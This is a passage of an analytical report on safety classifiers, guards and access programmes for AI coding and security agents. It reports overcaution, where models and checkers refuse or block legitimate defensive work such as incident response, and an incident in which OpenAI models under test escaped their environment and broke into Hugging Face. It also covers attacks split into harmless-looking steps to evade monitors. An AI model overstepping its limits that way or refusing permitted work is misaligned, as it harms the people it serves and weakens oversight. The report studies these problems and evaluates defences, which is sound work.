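The likely reason is that the checkers lacked the rules they needed. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool output. A careful person with the same information could not have recognised most of these actions as forbidden either, but might have asked the user. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do. It also helped the agents, which proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated.

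The researchers took these limits from the answer key, so the added sentences were always complete and correct. In practice, users would have to write the limits themselves, and incomplete ones would presumably help less.

A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the drop came from refusals rather than better judgement. Opus refused all 197 requests to reason about a flagged action, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code blocked 134 with Opus, up from 23 with the original checker.

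Clearer policies helped other models too. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), all twelve models in one comparison caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms when their policy included examples. For instance, Perplexity Decider's recall rose from 86.4% to 98.5%, and its false positive rate fell from 1.12% to 0.37%.

Some guards do not use information about permission even when they have it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight set-ups on 160 cases in which the same operation was sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden, such as a refund before and after a manager withdrew an employee's authority to issue it. Qwen3Guard approved all 80 permitted operations but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This is unsurprising, since its fixed policy covers harmful content, which does not include refunds. Gpt-oss-safeguard,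 which accepts a written policy, judged all 160 cases correctly, but on a second set, built from the rules of real access-control software, it wrongly denied 174 of 767 permitted requests.

### What if the command hides its effects?

Even a complete statement of permission does not reveal what a Makefile will delete. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that blocks the twin has raised a false alarm.

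| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 67.6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, given the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, also given the command's effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Qwen3Guard blocked no commands, so its small apparent benefit is chance. The researchers ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so the result applies to Claude Code's rules and not to Anthropic's usual classifier.

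The last two rows use the same model. Given only the conversation, it prevented most of the harm by blocking many commands, including most of the safe twins. For the last row, the researchers first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project, recorded which files it changed, and gave the model a short report. If the model blocked the command, they restored the copy to its earlier state. False alarms almost disappeared, and harm also fell.

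The test favours this method because the researchers hid the danger from anyone who reads only the text. The gap was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where 6.7% ended in harm with the method, compared with 14.8% for auto mode and 19.7% with no approver. A trial run is safe only if its effects can be undone, so the researchers disabled the network during each run. Restoring the files would not bring back a password that the command had already sent to someone else.

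## What has misfiring cost defenders, and what do access programmes change?

In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands. It finished the work with a model on its own servers. This is the best-documented case of safeguards obstructing a defender, although the company did not say in its first account how much time it lost. Anthropic and OpenAI's access programmes now cover this kind of work, relaxing some safeguards for vetted defenders. But a security team has to apply and prove its identity, which is hard to do during an attack.

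### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), an AI agent system broke into the company's systems through a malicious dataset, which ran code on a server when the company processed it. The agent system then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend. The log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events.

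Hugging Face wanted language models to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, find which credentials the attacker had touched, separate real damage from decoys, and list indicators of compromise, the traces that would reveal the same attacker elsewhere. The requests had to include real attack commands, exploit code and material from the attacker's control system. When the company sent them to commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked them.

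Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so no provider could block the requests. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left its systems.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The names come from a longer report that Hugging Face published on July 27. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) says the models refused "a large part" of the work, which is not a rate. It is also unclear which safeguard was responsible, because the first account describes blocked requests and the second describes models that refused.

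Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 treats log analysis and incident response as benign, so blocking this work was a mistake by the company's own standard. But the log of a real attack contains many commands that the same classifiers should stop, and perhaps only a short instruction at the top shows that the sender wants them explained.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a combination of its own models. They had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and looked for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI later explained that the models had left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages.

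Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an incident. It has an interest in this advice because its business is hosting open-weight models. But it also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

### The "safety penalty"

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, used the incident to argue that defenders face a "safety penalty", meaning the time they lose when safeguards built to protect the public block legitimate security work. An analyst whose model refuses to decode a malicious script has to do it by hand, while an attacker with an unrestricted model loses no time.

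Talos thinks the penalty used to be worth paying because the leading commercial models were far ahead. In its view, open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the newest commercial models have come with tighter safeguards. It wants the organisation that uses a model to decide what the model may do, and describes four ways to get there:

- **Host a model.** The company has full control, but buying the hardware can take months and few security teams have the staff to run it.
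- **Rent servers from a provider that adds no filters of its own.** This needs less expertise, but dedicated servers are often scarce.
- **Keep a commercial model and send refused tasks to a smaller model.** The company then has to maintain two systems that may interpret the same request differently.
- **Share a model with other companies in the same industry.** The members would have to agree on rules, and an attack on the whole industry would make them all need it at once.

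Talos supports its argument with an example but no measurements. It tells security teams to track how often their models refuse, but gives no refusal rate. Talos also says that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face mentions no delay in its July 16 account, though the failed requests must have taken some time. Talos is probably right that most companies would have lost more time, since few have Hugging Face's experience with open-weight models.

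Cisco sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it could profit if more companies ran their own models.

Refusals can also help attackers more directly. ESET, a security company, found a malicious script with a comment that appears designed to make an AI analyst refuse to examine the script. If a model helps with most of a program but declines to discuss one part, the refusal may reveal a vulnerability there.

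### Security companies turn to several models

By September 2026, security companies were redesigning their products to allow switching models when one refused a request, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). Fifteen of them had formed the Agentic SOC Alliance in July. (A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for attacks.) The alliance proposed a design that keeps a customer's security data separate from the AI model, so the model is easy to replace.

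One of TechTarget's examples comes from ExtraHop, which sells threat detection. Its staff asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a known Windows vulnerability in a lab exercise, and many of the models refused. The article doesn't say how many models they tried.

Security companies also have reasons unrelated to refusals for using several models. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A product that combines models could find more vulnerabilities even if no model ever refused. It would also make the seller less dependent on any one AI company's prices and policies. The move to several models is evidence that refusals bother these companies, but it doesn't show how much of their work the refusals stop.

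### Complaints from individual users

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a developer's claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Nobody can judge the refusals without seeing the bugs and the requests. Fixing a known vulnerability is normally benign, but a developer who requests a fix may also ask for a working exploit to prove the bug is real.

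Users have also complained about the access programmes. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user says they had approved access for more than a month, then lost it through an error by OpenAI. The user had to verify again, and OpenAI then judged them ineligible. A second user in the thread, who had been working with Codex, also lost access in August. OpenAI confirms on its help pages that such an error removed access from some individual accounts. It apologised and asked those users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

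In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that Anthropic's programme accepted them instantly, while OpenAI's rejected them even though they had passed its identity check. The researcher suspected a bug. OpenAI considers more than identity, so passing the check and being rejected don't necessarily conflict.

These cases show that the problems occur, but not how often, because people who get an answer at the first attempt rarely start a thread about it. Measuring the false refusal rate would require a random sample of security requests labelled by experts, as it would for blocks. To show what an access programme changes, a provider would need to publish how many applied, what share it approved, how long applicants waited, and how often the same users were blocked before and after approval.

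### Who gets access to what?

A classifier cannot identify defenders from their prompts, so both companies check users in advance. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. The table is based on the terms Anthropic had published by early December.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
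| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

All three tiers include Anthropic's Mythos models and recent Opus and Sonnet models. Applicants need a paid plan. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

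OpenAI's programme started as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now part of a group of security products called Daybreak. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered verified defenders "more precise safeguards" and a separate, more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The current tiers keep that division. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, including incident response and malware analysis, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. According to the terms OpenAI had published by the end of November, what a user gets depends on the model as well as the tier.

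| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

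(Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval can get fewer refusals on the models in the second row.)

Individuals can apply only for Blue, so even an independent researcher verified by OpenAI normally faces standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. By contrast, Anthropic gives individuals access to Mythos 5.2 through its lowest tier.

Some activities are off limits for everyone. Anthropic's prohibitions for all tiers include mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. OpenAI forbids work on any system the user neither owns nor has explicit permission to test.

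Both companies verify users but can't easily verify each job. A qualified penetration tester might attack a company that never hired them. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it relies on the team's word for this. This helps explain why the companies also want to monitor what approved users do.

### What must defenders give up?

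An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its API keys (the passwords programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and no longer allow long-lived keys.

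Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of expertise. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and show a recent contract, test report or client reference.

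OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. It does not offer Daybreak in every region. Organisations go through a business check. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, they must also use single sign-on for Daybreak Red, and programs using GPT-6 Cyber can normally connect only from approved internet addresses. Approved defenders can still meet standard refusals, because Daybreak is off until an administrator enables it and some users must also switch it on before a request.

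Data retention may be the hardest condition for some defenders. To look for misuse, Anthropic keeps data from everyone in its programme except organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. OpenAI treats a no-retention agreement as a separate request. Hugging Face valued keeping its log, which referred to stolen credentials, in-house, and neither programme offers that by default.

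The rules are also awkward for companies that defend others. Anthropic's approval at first covers only a company's own systems, so a firm that investigates break-ins for clients needs a second approval, which Anthropic aims to process in about a week. Anthropic accepts applications for some defensive products, but not yet for those whose customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars customer-facing use of Daybreak and refers companies that want it to a partner programme. These limits give security vendors another reason to run their own models.

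Anthropic may turn down legitimate applicants too. According to the October version of its terms, Anthropic considers the risk that others could divert an applicant's access or force the applicant to share it, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that such decisions give AI companies a new kind of power by letting them help determine which defenders can use the strongest tools.

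### How much does access help?

The clearest figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August. OpenAI measured how often its models complete requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
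| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

At the time, Blue removed the safeguards that screen cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but left the model unchanged. That raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the remaining failures must therefore have come from the model's own training, and OpenAI had to train a different model to reduce them. Loosening only the classifier may help penetration testers very little.

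The result is much weaker evidence about Blue's intended users, because OpenAI published no such figure for incident response or malware analysis, where the model is more willing to help and the classifier may cause a larger share of the failures. The test also measures only whether requests were completed, not whether the answers were good. OpenAI wrote the test and published the results while launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, although the 2.0% figure reflects poorly on Daybreak Blue.

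Anthropic doesn't say how often its approved users still meet refusals and blocks.

After the Hugging Face incident, Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, said that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. That was an overstatement, since OpenAI's trusted-access programme already existed in June. But her advice to keep a self-hosted model as a backup still makes sense. The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, so even a two-day review of an access application would have taken up much of it. Under today's terms, a team approved beforehand could send its log to Claude with fewer blocks if it accepted the data retention.

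### Should providers block by default?

The providers' case starts with what their models can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could combine, both in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It also found three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database, and more than 400 in the core of a popular operating system, which could give an attacker extra privileges. A criminal with the same model could presumably have found them too. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cyber ability, below its "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, days before that launch, OpenAI delayed a stronger model, Astra, because it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

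The Hugging Face break-in is even better evidence of models' ability because it happened on real systems. OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw, escaped from their test environment and broke into the company. Talos says OpenAI had deliberately removed the models' safeguards for the test. The incident shows what a capable model can do without safeguards, though defenders often cite it as a reason to loosen them.

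None of this measures how many attacks the blocks prevent. An attacker blocked by one model can try another, so the critics argue that the blocks are pointless. Talos claims that state-backed hackers moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, but gives no figures. David Sacks, a technology investor, wrote after the incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle".

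The critics have good evidence that unrestricted models are easy to get. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. There is much less evidence of how often attackers use such models, or how much damage they do with them. The Hugging Face attack isn't evidence of either, because the intruder was a set of OpenAI models in a test that went wrong.

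The dispute depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best commercial ones at hacking. George Kurtz, the head of the security company CrowdStrike, says they are "getting almost as good". If he is right, blocking the commercial models does little to hinder attackers but still slows defenders. If the gap is large, blocks at least keep the strongest abilities away from attackers until open-weight models catch up. GLM-5.2's work for Hugging Face doesn't settle how large the gap is, because reading an attack log is a different skill from finding an unknown flaw and using it to break in.

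## What would a classifier built for code need?

Training on developers' own messages removed most of the vocabulary errors in toxicity detectors such as ToxiCR, but no amount of it would let a classifier determine who owns a server or what a program will download when it runs. Researchers and AI companies have suggested three further changes: judging a request by what the answer would contain, checking what code does as well as how it reads, and looking at many requests together. None of the three appears to have a published error rate from a live service.

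### Judge the content, not the stated purpose

Many refusal policies depend on the topic of a request or on the purpose the user gives. The purpose is a poor guide because attackers have every reason not to state theirs. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three leading models received a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, copy them elsewhere and delete a day of logs. All three refused when the request opened with a malicious purpose and complied when it didn't, although the requested actions were identical.

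The researchers, most of them at the security company Irregular, therefore ignore what users say about themselves and rate the technical content of a request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None to nearly all (4 levels) |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user is an attacker | Negligible to catastrophic (5 levels) |
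| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to expert with 10 or more years' experience (4 levels) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Negligible to essential (4 levels) |
| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users make similar requests | Extremely rare to extremely common (5 levels) |

As an example of the first dimension, suppose a user asks a model to scan a private Python codebase. Looking for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to exploit them. If the model also writes the exploit, it does the main technical work, and if it then finds targets on the internet and runs the exploit against them, it does nearly everything.

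Technical complexity can count for or against a request. A simple answer gives an attacker little that a web search wouldn't, while a sophisticated one could help a novice attacker or a novice defender.

Linder and colleagues estimate harm for a single answer, because a small share of attacks causes most of the damage. They estimate benefit across all the legitimate users who might send a similar request, so refusing a request that thousands of administrators make every day loses more benefit than refusing one they make once a year.

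The framework separates some requests that existing catalogues of attacks group together. MITRE ATT&CK, for example, has one technique for persistence through scripts that run automatically when a computer starts or a user logs in. The experts rated a request to do this on Windows as low risk and quite common, since administrators often set up startup programs. They rated a similar request for a Cisco network device as medium risk, partly because detection is weaker on such devices, and as quite uncommon. Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 doesn't make this distinction, because it lists persistence as a single item.

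### How can one request get two verdicts?

Someone has to choose a policy for combining the ratings into a decision. Linder and colleagues give three examples but don't recommend any. The strictest allows a request only if its risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five dimensions.

The table shows how two of the paper's requests reach a verdict. In the first, a user asks a model to review a company's DNS settings, which direct traffic to its website and email, and to suggest protections against forgery. In the second, a user wants to stop a monitoring system from raising alarms about after-hours data transfers to certain addresses.

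| | Improve DNS settings | Silence some alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Minimal |
| Offensive risk | Medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate |
| Expected frequency | Quite uncommon | Quite uncommon |
| **Permissive policy** | Allow | Allow |
| **Middle policy** | Allow | Refuse |
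| **Strictest policy** | Refuse | Refuse |

The DNS request is medium risk, presumably because a bad change could take down the company's website or email. The strictest policy therefore refuses it, even though the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack and could help the company a good deal. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful defensive requests.

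The second request is harder to judge because an administrator may want to silence false alarms from a nightly backup, while an intruder may want to copy data out unnoticed. The permissive and middle policies lead to different decisions from the same ratings because they allow different amounts of risk. Written ratings, unlike a bare label of "unsafe", let a provider that gets a complaint check whether an expert rated the request wrongly or the rule was too strict.

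For one combination of the other four ratings, the middle policy allows a request that is quite common and refuses one that is quite uncommon. Favoring common requests protects the largest number of users, but it puts specialists at a disadvantage because much of their work is rare.

The framework is still far from a working classifier. Experts assigned the ratings by hand, and the researchers built no system to automate this, so there is no false positive or false negative rate. The experts sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommend using data on real requests instead. Irregular's summary of the work, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, describes the framework as expert judgement rather than objective measurement.

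The ratings don't depend on who is asking, so Linder and colleagues suggest more permissive policies for verified users. The access programmes now offer roughly this.

### Should an agent look at the target first?

Jones and colleagues focus on the target of an attack, which they want agents to inspect first, for example by checking a website's content and security certificate. They divide targets into three groups:

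- **Red:** government, healthcare, power grids and transport. The agent always refuses.
- **Green:** obvious practice targets, such as servers built for hacking exercises. The agent always helps.
- **Yellow:** everything else. The decision depends on the context.

The two frameworks would often agree. Both give a higher risk rating to a request that could cut off a hospital's emergency power. But Linder and colleagues would rate a request to write an exploit as a meaningful contribution to an attack even if the target were a practice server, whereas Jones and colleagues would allow it.

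The red group has an obvious drawback, because even a hospital's own security team would always be refused. Anthropic takes a different approach in its Specialized Access tier, which covers authorised attacks on critical systems. The yellow group is a bigger problem. Jones and colleagues say that most security work currently falls into it, but they leave its rules to future work with policymakers, security professionals and AI companies. Their framework therefore gives clear answers mainly in the easiest cases.

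The researchers also tested whether existing agents behave as the framework recommends. In a harder version of the toy exercises described earlier, they made detailed pages with the same 20 flaws appear to be part of real websites in the red group. An agent following the framework would inspect the site, conclude that it is real and refuse.

Only 18 of 800 runs followed that pattern. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every toy exercise but none of the realistic ones. GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, but it had first recognised the real site in only 13 of those runs. The instructions also appear to have differed between the two versions, so the target alone may not explain why the results changed so much.

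Recognising a real website didn't lead agents to refuse either. In nine further tasks, agents had to plan a security test of a real site without attacking it. When the researchers asked whether the site was real, individual models answered yes in 44% to 98% of cases, but six of the eight models never refused. Planning a test is less dangerous than carrying one out, so some of this help may have been reasonable. Still, the result suggests that more evidence won't help a model much unless the model also has a rule for using it.

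Neither group has tested a classifier or agent that follows its framework, so it is unknown whether either approach would stop more attacks or reduce false refusals in real use. Jones and colleagues also covered only website flaws, so their results may not carry over to malware or attacks on internal networks.

### What can static analysis find?

Static analysis examines code without running it. It can spot a database query that includes whatever a visitor types, or trace a password from the file that holds it to an outside address. GuardDog, one of the more accurate npm scanners described earlier, uses rules of this kind.

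But an analyser can't read code that a program downloads only when it runs, and it can't tell a backup tool from a program that steals data if they differ only in who owns the server that receives the files.

Meta's CodeShield uses static analysis to filter out insecure code written by a language model before anybody uses it. It relies on the Insecure Code Detector, for which Meta reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. The false positive rate, which these figures don't include, depends on how much of the tested code was insecure. It would be about 3% if half the code was insecure and about 0.4% if a tenth was.

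By comparison, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 2.7% of the insecure code in Poly-Guard when its input included the answer. The two tests used different code, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a tool made to find vulnerabilities detects insecure code far better than a general guard. CodeShield might still miss malware, since well-written ransomware may contain no insecure code.

### What do execution traces add?

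An execution trace records what a program does as it runs, such as the values of its variables, the files it changes or the addresses it contacts. A trace can reveal behaviour that is hard to find by reading the program, as well as any code that the program decodes or downloads while running. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the reports of changed files that helped GPT-5.6 Luna judge commands were a simple kind of trace.

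However, a trace covers only one run. A payroll program that deletes old records each January would show no deletions in a test run in June. Getting the trace also requires running untrusted code on a well-isolated computer. Even a complete trace won't show what the user had permission to do.

Predicting a trace would avoid the danger of running the code. *The Double Life of Code World Models* (Sahoo, 2025) tested this by having a language model predict what each program would do and checking the predictions for inconsistencies. The method detected 81.7% to 86.7% of the malicious programs but also flagged 97.5% to 100% of the harmless ones.

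The method flagged harmless programs at a higher rate than malicious ones, so a program that passed was more likely to be malicious than one that was flagged. Sahoo attributes the false alarms to mistakes in the predicted traces and badly set thresholds, and suggests running flagged programs in an isolated environment to check them. The study never ran any of the programs, so its results are evidence against this way of predicting traces, but not against using real traces.

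### Why look at many requests together?

Someone can split an attack into steps that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues consider this a basic limit of their framework, which rates one request at a time. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

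A series of requests can be stronger evidence of an attack than a single request. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as legitimate users to send a certain kind of request. One such request is weak evidence. If a user sends four different requests of this kind, and each is independent evidence, the odds that the user is an attacker rise by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, which raises the probability from 0.01% to about 0.8%.

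This pattern gives the provider a lot of information, but more than 99 of every 100 users who show it would still be legitimate. Penetration testers would be especially likely to show it, because they go through the same steps as an intruder. A pattern across requests can therefore justify a closer look at an account without justifying an automatic block.

### Monitoring without reading the conversations

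Finding such patterns requires the provider to keep data for some time. Many companies instead have zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring these organisations to accept data retention to use its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the retention period is 30 days and the requirement covers the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards.

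Banks, hospitals and other regulated companies found this difficult. Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September and opened as a public beta in November. With all its options on, it works like this:

1. The customer keeps the prompts and answers in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys.
2. Anthropic's or the cloud provider's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials.
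3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team investigates, using the conversations in its own storage.

Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the conversations. The system also looks for agents that go beyond what their users wanted, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

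OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI learns the type and severity of an alert and can use this to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and may share the conversations to appeal. A security company that is wrongly flagged could have to choose between revealing confidential work and accepting the decision.

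### What does this monitoring cost?

The customer loses less privacy than with ordinary retention, but still loses some. Automated systems analyse conversations that the provider would otherwise have discarded. The customer also has to protect a store of its own prompts and answers, which could be valuable to an intruder.

The customer has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, and also pays for the storage and loses some features. According to Anthropic, customers on the new arrangement can't submit new batch jobs, and using their own encryption key turns off structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format) on its most capable models. The no-retention promise doesn't cover uploaded files or code execution.

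Large companies can bear these burdens more easily. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company worked with more than 100 customers and consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100, along with every US bank that regulators consider systemically important. A security firm with five employees may have nobody free to review alerts.

The design could also make mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic says that human reviewers are useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but under this system those reviewers work for the customer. Anthropic doesn't use the conversations to train its classifiers either, so it may learn about false alarms only if customers report them. And if a company itself used Claude for attacks, its own staff would be reviewing the alerts. (Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should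 reduce this risk.)

The main limitation for defenders is that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards doesn't change how the model behaves, so it doesn't reduce refusals of individual requests. OpenAI argues that context from several interactions helps distinguish legitimate activity from misuse. That is plausible, but neither company has published detection or false alarm rates for its system.

### Which tests could measure an improvement?

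Published work supports five requirements for a test of classifiers on code and security requests.

A classifier built for code would need **matched harmful and harmless items**. One that reacts only to the subject will treat both members of a pair alike. Röttger and colleagues used this idea for ordinary prompts in XSTest, and Kang and colleagues used it for security requests in Poly-Guard. Linder and colleagues built pairs whose ratings differ on only one of five dimensions, so it is clear what should change the verdict. Wu and colleagues used safe twins to apply the idea to working code.

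A classifier built for code would need expert labels with reasons. Linder and colleagues criticize existing refusal benchmarks for labelling prompts as safe or unsafe without explaining how to decide. Three security experts had to agree on each question in 3R-Bench, and the Gemini study also used expert-labelled hard negatives.

**A classifier built for code would need plain and obfuscated versions of the same program.** *Digital Camouflage* compared the same functions before and after obfuscation. Without the plain versions, readers could not have known that obfuscation caused the rise in false alarms.

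A classifier built for code would need to be tested on whole sessions, because a test with single prompts would miss both the drop in help during the longer conversations in 3R-Bench and an agent's chance to inspect its target.

**Separate counts for blocks and refusals.** 3R-Bench and Jordan's study both do this.

The table compares five existing tests on four of these requirements. None of them pairs plain programs with obfuscated versions. A dash means the test covers only classifiers or approvers, so it has no model refusals to separate from blocks.

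| Test | Matched items | Expert labels | Whole sessions | Blocks counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly-Guard | Yes | No | No | – |
| 3R-Bench | No | Yes | Partly (prepared dialogues) | Yes |
| Student competition requests | No | No | No | No |
| Website tests by Jones and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| File-deletion tasks by Wu and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | – |

A "no" isn't always a fault, since Wu and colleagues could check whether a command had destroyed a file, which is better evidence of harm than an expert's opinion. The false-refusal prompts in CyberSecEval 2 and XSCode are all harmless, so they can test whether a model refuses too much but not whether it can tell a defender's request from an attacker's.

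The biggest gap in the evidence is that no published test appears to give guard models matched malicious and harmless programs, each in both plain and obfuscated form. As a result, there is no good estimate of how much obfuscation affects the rate at which these models miss malicious programs or flag harmless ones.
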